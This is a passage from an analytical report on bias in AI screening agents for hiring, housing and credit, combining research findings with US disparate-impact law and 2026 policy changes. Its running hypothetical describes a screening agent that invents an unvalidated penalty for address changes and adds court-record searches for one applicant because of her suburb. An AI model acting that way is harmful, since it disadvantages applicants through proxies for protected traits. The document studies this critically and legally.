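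Résumés contain fewer personal remarks than Reddit posts, but they often contain enough for a model to infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. None of the résumés included a name. The models that inferred ethnicity and gender from them had F1 scores, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

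Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, but inferring gender took several clues. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four clues. Weak clues add up in a real model much as they do in the 25-feature calculation. Real résumés would usually reveal less, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped clues, such as building computers for men and baking for women.

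If an employer deletes the language field, a model may still infer a candidate's background from the rest of the résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still identified which of five backgrounds a résumé was meant to suggest 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the cues were faintest.

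It is less clear that models act on what they recognise. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models and found that Chinese men usually ranked highest, with Malay and Indian women near the bottom. When each résumé competed with a neutral version, the best group's win rate was on average about 6.5 percentage points above the worst group's. By contrast, Chen and Xiao found that minority candidates' scores differed from those of otherwise identical Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

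The résumés may explain part of the disagreement. The ones Chen and Xiao used met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a difference to appear. Tan and colleagues built small weaknesses into theirs so that scores could rise or fall. A model's ability to recognise a group is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the group affected the decision.

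Applicants who use a chatbot to write their résumés may add clues to their gender without knowing it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that gender could still be inferred after the résumés were anonymised and gendered wording was removed. Accuracy was lowest for the model Qwen 8B, at 67%. Ethnicity was hard to infer.

The guesses can also be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged writers' ages and that their confidence was a poor match for their accuracy. An applicant can lose points because the agent thinks she belongs to group B, even if she doesn't.

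### What a search adds

Inferring a person's race gets easier once a search has recovered their name. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the race of 90.4% of 1,000 US local officials from their names and cities. Always guessing "white" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the model may have memorized details about some of the officials, since they are public figures. It was still more accurate than BISG, a standard method that combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their area, and than another method that used photographs as well as names. The model was considerably less accurate without the city, so looking up a person's address can improve inferences from their name.

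*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) comes closest to a live search for an applicant. The browsing models received only usernames from the social network X, for 48 invented accounts and 1,384 survey participants. They opened the profiles and predicted the users' demographics with "reasonable accuracy". The way they read profiles may also introduce gender and political biases against accounts with little activity, which would again affect people who leave few traces online.

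A persistent agent could collect much more than one profile. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a few facts about a person, searches, follows links and repeats this with what it learns. The agent also has a vision model, so it can add photographs to the profile.

The pages a model retrieves can also affect its judgement. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), stereotyped documents raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score on ambiguous questions from 17.75 to 24.09 for nationality, but only from 23.14 to 23.39 for disability. The models tested are old, and they answered test questions about stereotypes rather than choosing between applicants.

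The wording of a query affects which pages a search returns. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, rewrote 4,999 health questions in African American Language and gave both versions to six retrievers, the parts of search systems that pick out documents. Each retriever had to find the original doctor's answer among 112,165. It scored 1 for ranking that answer first, 1/2 for ranking it second and so on. All six scored lower on the rewritten questions, by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

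The rewriting added some errors, which probably exaggerated the effect. But real questions from patients showed a gap in the same direction, which was statistically significant for five of the six retrievers. Tang and colleagues also found that politically slanted questions brought back more articles with the same slant. In both cases the queries came from the people who wanted the answers, whereas a screening agent writes its own. If it copies phrases from an applicant's posts or cover letter into a query, the applicant's wording could skew the search results in the same way.

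No published hiring audit appears to have run live searches while varying applicants' identities. The first version of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) executes no tools, despite its name. Such an audit is difficult partly because invented applicants have no online history. Researchers would have to create a matching set of profiles for each identity, and the 48 invented X accounts suggest that this is feasible on a small scale.

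### Judging people by their dialect

Many people who use a dialect with their friends write their résumés in standard English. A search that returns their social-media posts can therefore bring dialect into the file for the first time.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, recount that most of the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The models were more favourable when the prompt named the race. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the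 gap between the models' associations with the dialect and with the named race. A test that states applicants' race could therefore miss bias against the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji applied the same method to housing, testing ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. In the tenant-screening version, the models were on average about 20% less likely to use a positive adjective for a writer of African American Vernacular English. "Trustworthy" and "reliable" were among the words most affected. Negative adjectives became only about 3% more likely.

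This only weakly supports the original finding. Changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue, moved the probabilities nearly as much. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative words by about 20%, but it also raised the probability of positive words by 10%. In a version about choosing a roommate, Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely. These figures can't show how many tenants would lose a flat.

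The effect may be stronger when a model compares people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair said the same thing in the two kinds of American English. When the models rated the tweets one at a time, they favoured the standard version, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they saw both together, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

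Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the same growth, so it may depend on the model. Naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gaps for two of the three models, which seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models produce more favorable output when race is explicit. Still, an agent that ranks applicants against one another is closer to the side-by-side test, so an audit that scores applicants one at a time could understate the agent's bias.

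### Summaries and discussions

Removing a name before the final decision doesn't help if the name has already influenced an earlier step. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write 982,656 short summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had to include three sentences stating facts and a fourth assessing how well the person fitted the job. Almost none of the summaries mentioned a name.

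The facts stayed much the same, but the assessments sometimes changed. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. Two of the four models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma, then scored each candidate's fit for the job out of 10, working from the résumé or from a summary that Gemma had written. Nghiem and colleagues counted how often two names for the same résumé fell on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6:

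| What the judge saw | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the résumés differed consistently between racial groups. That pattern largely disappeared when scores were based on the assessment sentence alone, but individual decisions became less stable. Much of that instability was noise, since between 72% and 88% of the cases that changed unusually much with a new name also changed that much when the model ran again with the same name. Summaries can therefore preserve a name's effect after the employer deletes the name, but this experiment did not find that they consistently disadvantaged any group.

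When several agents discuss a case, the group's bias can differ from that of each agent. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems, each with three different language models. Twelve systems predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether customers of a German bank were a high credit risk. The models read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds, usually until all three agreed. One measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and women.

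In one of the income systems, the three models had gaps of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone. Together they had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format of the discussion. Another trio had gaps of 0.080, 0.109 and 0.158 alone, and 0.080 or 0.099 together. Across all comparisons between a system and one of its members, the median change in the gap was a 3% fall for income and an 8% fall for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. So an employer who has tested each sub-agent separately still needs to test the whole system.

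The first example is less dramatic than it looks, because each model already had a sizeable gap on its own and the increase involves very few people. The income test used 488 profiles, and if about a third were women, as in the full dataset, four more correct predictions about women would be enough to produce the increase. A gap in accuracy is also different from a gap in who gets approved. And because the prompts stated each person's gender, the models could use it directly, without proxies. So it is still an inference that a discussion could strengthen a proxy, as when the reviewing agent seized on 412's "instability".

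## The disparate-impact test, step by step

Nobody at the freight company meant to mark down applicant 412 for belonging to group B, so if she sued in the United States, she would most likely claim disparate impact. She must first identify a practice and show that it caused a disparity. The company then tries to justify the practice, and even if it succeeds, she can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Courts developed these steps for tests and rules that stay the same for everyone, and some of them apply poorly to an agent.

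### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that screened job candidates using a high-school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. Both disproportionately excluded Black candidates, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025, *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*).

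*Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate-impact claims harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers who canned the fish were not white, while most workers in other jobs were. The Court held that this comparison was not enough to support a claim, and that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. They also had to persuade the court that the practice was unjustified.

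Congress put that burden on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII. It kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice. This history comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law. OLC also argues that the usual reading of the Act is unconstitutional.

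When a plaintiff wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the court can award back pay and order the employer to change the practice. It cannot award damages, although it can for disparate treatment.

### Identifying the practice

Applicant 412 can most easily challenge the deduction of two points for each recent change of address. The deduction is in a program that the agent wrote, it applies to all 1,000 applicants, and anyone with access can read it. The phrase "some instability" in her summary is harder to challenge because the agent may not have written it about anyone else. The words "court" and "complaint", which the agent added to its search for her because of her suburb, are harder to challenge for the same reason.

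She could say more generally that the agent looks for signs of unreliability in public records and lowers the scores of people who have them. That describes how the agent treats every applicant, even if the signs differ. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988). According to FindLaw, it disagreed with an appeals court that had refused to apply disparate-impact analysis to a bank's discretionary promotions. A supervisor's unguided judgement can therefore count as a practice, and an agent's probably can too.

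An agent may be easier to challenge than a group of supervisors. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as one class, largely because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. A company that runs one model with one set of instructions has a more uniform process, even if the model treats individual files differently.

The 1991 Act also allows a claimant to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". For an agent, whether they can be separated depends heavily on the company's records. If the company kept full traces and can rerun the same version of the model with one element removed, a court may expect her to identify which element caused the harm. If it kept only final scores, or if its summaries blended the address history with everything else, she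 has a good argument for challenging the process as a whole, and the company could then have to justify everything the agent did.

Elements that serve the same purpose may also count as one practice. Congress's official interpretive memorandum for the Act gives the example of minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards, both meant to measure strength. By analogy, if the agent uses changes of address, short jobs and employment gaps to judge "stability", applicant 412 might be able to challenge all three together.

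The company cannot defend itself by pointing to balanced final results if an earlier stage disproportionately excluded one group. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written examination for supervisors in a state agency. According to FindLaw, 54% of Black candidates passed, which was about 68% of the pass rate for white candidates, and those who failed were not considered further. The state later promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than white candidates, but the Court held that this was not a defence. A search filter that disproportionately removes group B is open to the same challenge, even if the recruiter then favours the remaining members of group B.

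### Showing that it caused the disparity

Suppose the recruiter interviews the top 100 applicants, of whom 82 are from group A and 18 from group B. The selection rates are 11.7% and 6%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.51. That is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but it doesn't prove that the address deduction is responsible. The groups might differ in experience, or another criterion might be causing the gap.

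Suppose an expert reruns the ranking without the deduction, changing nothing else, and the top 100 contains 74 people from A and 26 from B. The ratio rises to 0.82. The deduction therefore took eight interviews away from group B and alone pushed the ratio below four-fifths. This is the kind of evidence needed to meet the causation requirement.

The deduction is unusually easy to isolate because it is a line of code. If the expert instead removed the court search for applicant 412, the agent might choose different searches on the rerun, and her score could change for reasons unrelated to the court search. The applicant also has to get access to the system first, and before a lawsuit she normally sees only her own rejection.

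### Job-relatedness and business necessity

Once she has shown causation, the company must prove that the deduction is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The usual evidence is a validation study. In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines recognise three kinds of validity, and the address deduction would be hard to justify under any of them.

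**Criterion-related validity** requires data showing that a procedure predicts important parts of job performance. The company would need address histories for past dispatchers and some measure of how well they did the job, but the agent made up its rule without either.

**Content validity** requires the procedure to be a representative sample of the job. A route-planning exercise could qualify, since dispatchers plan routes, but a measure based on moving home would not, since that isn't part of the job.

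**Construct validity** requires the procedure to measure a characteristic that matters for the job, such as reliability. The company would have to show that people who move often are less reliable, and that the deduction doesn't mostly measure whether someone rents.

The agent can easily write a fluent paragraph on why night dispatchers need stable lives. The paragraph would explain the rule but not validate it, because it would contain no evidence about dispatchers.

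Criteria that change from one applicant to the next are even harder to validate. If the agent applies a rule to 20 people and then drops it, there will never be enough people to study. The company could fix the criteria before it opens applications and validate those. Or it could validate the final score as a single procedure by having the agent score people whose later performance the company knows. The result would hold only for the version tested, because Gao and Jiang found that changing the design can change who advances.

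Even a properly conducted study can support the use of a proxy. In the invented records of past dispatchers, high schools predict who stays only because they indicate group membership. Their correlation with staying is weak, at about 0.10, but chance alone would produce one that strong in only about 1 of 700 samples. A study that tested only the overall correlation would therefore support using the schools as a criterion. Anyone validating an agent's criteria should also check the prediction within groups and ask whether the outcome itself is fair. Here, supervisors had given group B the worst shifts.

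### The less discriminatory alternative

If the company justifies the deduction, applicant 412 can still win by showing that the company refused an alternative that would have served its purpose with less disparity. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall because its shelves are high, when step stools might work as well.

For software, the obvious alternative is often the same system without the disputed feature. If the ranking without the deduction picks equally good dispatchers, its ratio of 0.82 makes it a strong alternative. Dropping one criterion may also counter the defense of a company that has validated only the agent's overall score, because a score can be useful overall even if one criterion adds nothing.

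A trial shift would probably be a better test of dispatchers, but giving one to 1,000 people would be expensive. OLC argues that an alternative has to match the original on cost as well as effectiveness, and cites *Wards Cove* for this. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The passage about cost in *Wards Cove* comes from an opinion in *Watson* that only four justices joined, so its authority is debatable. It is also unclear when an employer has "refused" an alternative that nobody proposed. A company that tested the ranking without the deduction, saw the result and kept the deduction would struggle to argue that it hadn't refused the alternative.

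### The flat

The Fair Housing Act does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Texas non-profit had accused the state of placing too much subsidised housing in mostly Black city neighbourhoods and too little in white suburbs. The Court relied partly on the Act's wording, which bans refusals to sell or rent because of race and also makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The quoted phrase refers to a result rather than a motive. The Federalist Society notes that Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that *Griggs* itself was wrong.

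The Court also limited these claims by imposing a "robust causality requirement". A court should dismiss a case early if the claimant has neither alleged facts nor produced statistics that connect the policy to the disparity. The case summary *Fair Housing Act* gives the Court's own example of why this connection can be hard to show, noting that many factors affect where developers build. To defend its policy, a housing provider has to show that the policy serves a valid interest, whereas an employer has to show that its policy is related to the job.

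Only one person got the two-bedroom flat, so the rejected applicant can't calculate a meaningful selection rate from that decision alone. She would need results from the property manager's other lettings, or figures on how a rule such as "no eviction filings" affects renters in the area. If the agent weighed filings heavily for some applicants and ignored them for others, she would first have to show that there was a rule at all.

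The manager might reply that other landlords created the difference in eviction filings. The Court did want to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, but this defense has limits. Duke Power did not create the segregated schools that left fewer Black workers with diplomas. It lost because it turned that difference into a barrier to jobs. The manager's agent would do the same with the filings, and whether that is lawful should depend on how well filings predict unpaid rent.

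In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed deleting its three-step test for disparate-impact claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that the department would leave courts to settle the test, and that it did not argue the claims are invalid. Lehman expects this to create more variation between regions, which would make cases harder for tenants with little money.

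### The loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, marital status and other traits, but it has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable". Three days after its Title VII opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that the Act therefore covers only intentional discrimination. It applied the rule from *Inclusive Communities* that a statute allows disparate-impact claims only if its text refers to the consequences of an action and not just to the mindset behind it.

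The argument that the statute covers disparate impact rests on history. The Federal Reserve Board read it that way in 1977, relying on what members of Congress had written about the 1976 amendments, and some lower courts agreed. OLC itself advised informally in 2018 that this reading was reasonable. It now explains that courts at the time deferred to reasonable agency readings but now look for the single best one. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) argues in its complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* that abandoning the old reading contradicts fifty years of consistent authority.

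The Supreme Court has never decided the question. In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict under both the housing and credit statutes, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to de Kervor and Levine (2026). OLC has the better argument on the text alone, but courts that already accept these claims might not abandon them because of an executive-branch opinion.

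A mortgage applicant can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, but an applicant for a small personal loan usually cannot. If OLC is right, the personal loan applicant may have no federal disparate-impact claim when the agent lowers her score because former students of her college often default. She would have to show that the lender deliberately used the college as a stand-in for race.

### When using a proxy becomes intentional

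Even OLC agrees that deliberately using a proxy is disparate treatment. In a footnote to the credit opinion, it accepts that a creditor discriminates intentionally if it uses a neutral trait because it believes the trait correlates with a protected one. So the manager who tells the agent to favour certain suburbs to avoid group B gains nothing from the current hostility to disparate impact.

Knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group is usually not enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the state gave veterans priority for government jobs, knowing that nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because the state had not adopted it, even in part, to disadvantage women. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts use its idea of intent more widely. Prince and Schwarcz suggest an exception for people who know that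 their software discriminates and keep using it, but *Feeney* makes that exception less secure than it sounds.

The company's knowledge still matters as evidence. Suppose an audit shows the freight company that applicants' high schools predict who will stay only because they reveal group membership. If the company keeps using the high schools for their predictive value, it is knowingly using group membership to predict who will stay. That looks much more like disparate treatment than keeping a lifting test that women pass less often. Refusing an equally good alternative can also suggest that the stated business reason is a pretext, as the Supreme Court held in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975).

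These cases don't settle whether the agent's own notes can establish intent. If a note reads "probably group B, likely to leave", group membership has influenced the score, but perhaps no person knew. The company could argue that intent requires a human decision. That argument gets weaker once an employee has read the note and left the system running.

At least one official definition is much broader. In July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds, the attorney general said that neutral criteria can be unlawful if they "correlate with" protected attributes, even if no one uses them as substitutes. Taken literally, "correlate with" would cover almost any fact about a person. De Kervor and Levine point out that the definition relies on the effects-based reasoning that the administration otherwise rejects.

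### The constitutional objection

The objection grew out of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won. The Court held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

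The majority did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Justice Scalia (2009), who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the Court had only postponed that question. OLC's opinion of 9 June 2026 develops his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race.
2. The government also may not require or pressure private employers to do so.
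3. An employer that changes a practice in order to alter the racial balance is discriminating by race, even if the new practice is neutral on its face.
4. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal effects puts employers under constant pressure to make such changes.
5. A law with this effect must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, for instance by remedying specific past discrimination. Congress never made the findings that would justify it.

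OLC concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, but it tries to save the statute by reading it narrowly. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to identify practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. OLC models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited claims under part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that welcomed the opinion, overstated it in a headline saying that OLC had found disparate-impact liability itself unconstitutional.

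OLC would change the test so that an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that ordinary selection procedures are job-related. The claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that a specific alternative would be less harmful and equally effective.

Applicant 412 would probably lose under this version because it is plausible that people who move often are less reliable on night shifts, and the company wouldn't need data to support that claim. Under the usual reading, the company has to prove the connection.

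### Replies to the objection

Critics have attacked the argument's third and fourth steps, its use of *Callais*, and OLC's narrow reading of the statute. The narrow reading is the easiest to challenge. Under the 1991 Act, the employer has to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and the statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of producing evidence and of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour would undo much of that requirement. The National Women's Law Center (2026) notes in its explainer on the opinion that Congress passed this provision to reject *Wards Cove*. In *Griggs*, the Court also imposed liability after lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. OLC answers that there was a serious risk of such intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company,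 but the Court did not base its decision on it.

Scalia had suggested that the law might be justified as a tool for exposing hidden intent to discriminate. He doubted that this justification fitted the statute, because the statute gives employers no good-faith defence. OLC adopts the justification and rewrites the test to fit it.

*EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) summarises a statement by a group of former EEOC leaders, who argue that OLC offers no evidence that employers are pressured to use quotas. They also describe disparate impact as one of the few legal protections that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers. Employers can already avoid quotas, since the law lets them keep a practice with unequal results if they can justify it. OLC would reply that validating a practice is so burdensome that quotas can look easier. It counts between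 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each kind of validation study.

The third step, that any change made for the sake of racial balance is discrimination, has the widest consequences for anyone correcting an agent. The *Ricci* majority did not go that far, and said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg saw no conflict between the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact (quoted in *Disparate Treatment and Equal Protection*, Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2009). Some scholars read *Ricci* as a case about visible victims, people who had studied for an exam and then had their results discarded.

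On that reading, the freight company faces much less legal risk if it removes the address deduction before the next hiring round than if it cancels interviews already offered. Recording the neutral reason for the change, that nobody has shown the deduction predicts anything, would also help.

*Callais* is weaker support than OLC suggests, because it concerned voting districts. OLC also quotes a Supreme Court order of 2 June 2026, *Allen v. Milligan*, on resolving the tension between disparate-impact claims under Title VII and "our colorblind Constitution". OLC added the references to disparate impact and Title VII in square brackets. The original sentence, which Misrule of Law (2026) reproduces, is about vote-dilution claims under the Voting Rights Act.

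The justices may still extend the reasoning. In *Inclusive Communities*, they warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But the decision upheld disparate-impact claims with safeguards, and Title VII already requires more than a disparity. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) interviews lawyers who see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

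### What the opinion binds

Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. *The Death of Disparate Impact* (Epstein Becker Green, 2026) says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Executive agencies customarily treat OLC's opinions as authoritative, so the broader view is probably right about the opinion's legal reasoning. The opinion's direct subject is still the EEOC's guidelines, and even those did not change automatically (Parsons Behle, 2026).

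Courts, state agencies and private claimants are free to ignore OLC's version of the test. Applicant 412 can still sue under Title VII once she has filed a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency refuses to pursue it. Epstein Becker Green reported in summer 2026 that no court had yet considered OLC's version.

OLC also expressly left age discrimination aside, because the Constitution treats age less strictly than race. The opinion doesn't change the Americans with Disabilities Act, which separately bans selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people. Claims that an agent penalises graduation years or employment gaps caused by illness therefore don't depend on how the dispute over race and Title VII is resolved.

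## Which rules apply at the end of 2026 and who is liable

US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination, but applicants and states can still sue under the same statutes. Several states and the European Union have added duties specific to AI. Under nearly all of these laws, the freight company is liable for what its screening agent does. The main question in a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of human-resources software, is whether a vendor that supplies such an agent is also liable.

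### Federal law

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" (quoted in Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). It also directs agencies to give enforcement a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit, so its effect depends mostly on three agencies: the EEOC for hiring, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for tenancy, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for credit.

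| | Hiring | Tenancy | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991 | The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans intentional discrimination; the Supreme Court has not decided whether it covers disparate impact |
| Agency rule | The EEOC sent the rescission of its 1978 selection guidelines for White House review in October 2026 and planned for it to take effect in January 2027 | HUD proposed on 14 January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules; this was still a proposal in April | A rule in effect since 21 July 2026 dropped disparate impact; two lawsuits challenge it |
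| Enforcement policy | Since 30 September 2025, the EEOC has not investigated claims based solely on disparate impact | Since September 2025, HUD has put intentional discrimination first | The CFPB no longer uses disparate impact under the Act |
| Private claims | Available after a charge to the EEOC | Available directly in court | Available for deliberate proxies; for disparate impact, it depends on the court |

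If applicant 412 sues the freight company, she will probably have to do so without the EEOC's help. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the agency has decided to stop investigating such cases. An EEOC investigator could have demanded the agent's traces before any lawsuit. Without an EEOC investigation, she has to sue first and request the traces in discovery, when each side hands over evidence.

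The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the selection guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. On that timetable, the guidelines would still be in force at the end of 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House. After rescission, employers would still have to prove that a practice is job-related, but they would lose a recognised method of doing so. Ogletree Deakins points out that courts may continue to treat the guidelines' methods as persuasive, so an employer that discards its validation records could lose evidence it needs.

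A separate EEOC proposal may matter more to auditors because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors need to know who belongs to a group to calculate its selection rate. As of July 2026, the proposal had not yet gone out for public comment.

The EEOC also voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening people with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An agent that searches court records by default makes this screening much easier. The vote gives employers no new legal defence, and a blanket penalty for a criminal record is still open to challenge if it falls more heavily on one racial group.

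In housing, HUD has decided to prioritise claims of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The January 2026 proposal would go further (Lehman), but a final version might not last. HUD issued an earlier rule narrowing the disparate impact test in September 2020 (Federal Register, 2026), and a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect.

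Tenants may come to depend more on state and local agencies, some of which receive HUD money for enforcing fair-housing law. The administration tried to attach new conditions to this money, but a coalition of 16 attorneys general won relief from those conditions in September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit* (2026).

The rules for credit have changed most. The CFPB posted its final rule on Regulation B on 21 April 2026, largely as proposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule removes the "effects test", credit law's term for disparate impact. But Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns creditors that intentionally using proxies is still illegal, and that state lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may still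 make them liable for disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought one of the two lawsuits against the rule.

### State laws that reach screening agents

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they will keep enforcing civil rights law in housing, lending and employment, according to NFHA (2026), the alliance that is suing over the credit rule. Some states have also written new law. In lending, Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association.

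California employment rules in force since October 2025 explicitly regulate proxies. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, and treat it as a selection criterion that an employer may have to justify. This definition is broader than Prince and Schwarcz's, which requires more than correlation. Employers must keep data from their automated systems, probably including an agent's traces, for four years. In deciding a claim, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

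From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require larger businesses to tell people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring, housing or lending, and usually to let them opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Relying on this exception without testing the agent is therefore risky.

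Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. The same law forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups and requires them to give notice that they use AI in recruitment and hiring. It does not ban every use of ZIP codes, so an agent that uses one to calculate a night-shift commute may well be within the law. Comparing how the agent treats applicants from two neighbourhoods equally far from the depot would help to show whether it is.

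New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in December 2025 and cover employment, housing and credit, including decisions made with automated tools. They could make a large difference to the borrower whose score fell because of her college, since she could base her claim on the unequal effect even if federal law required her to prove intent.

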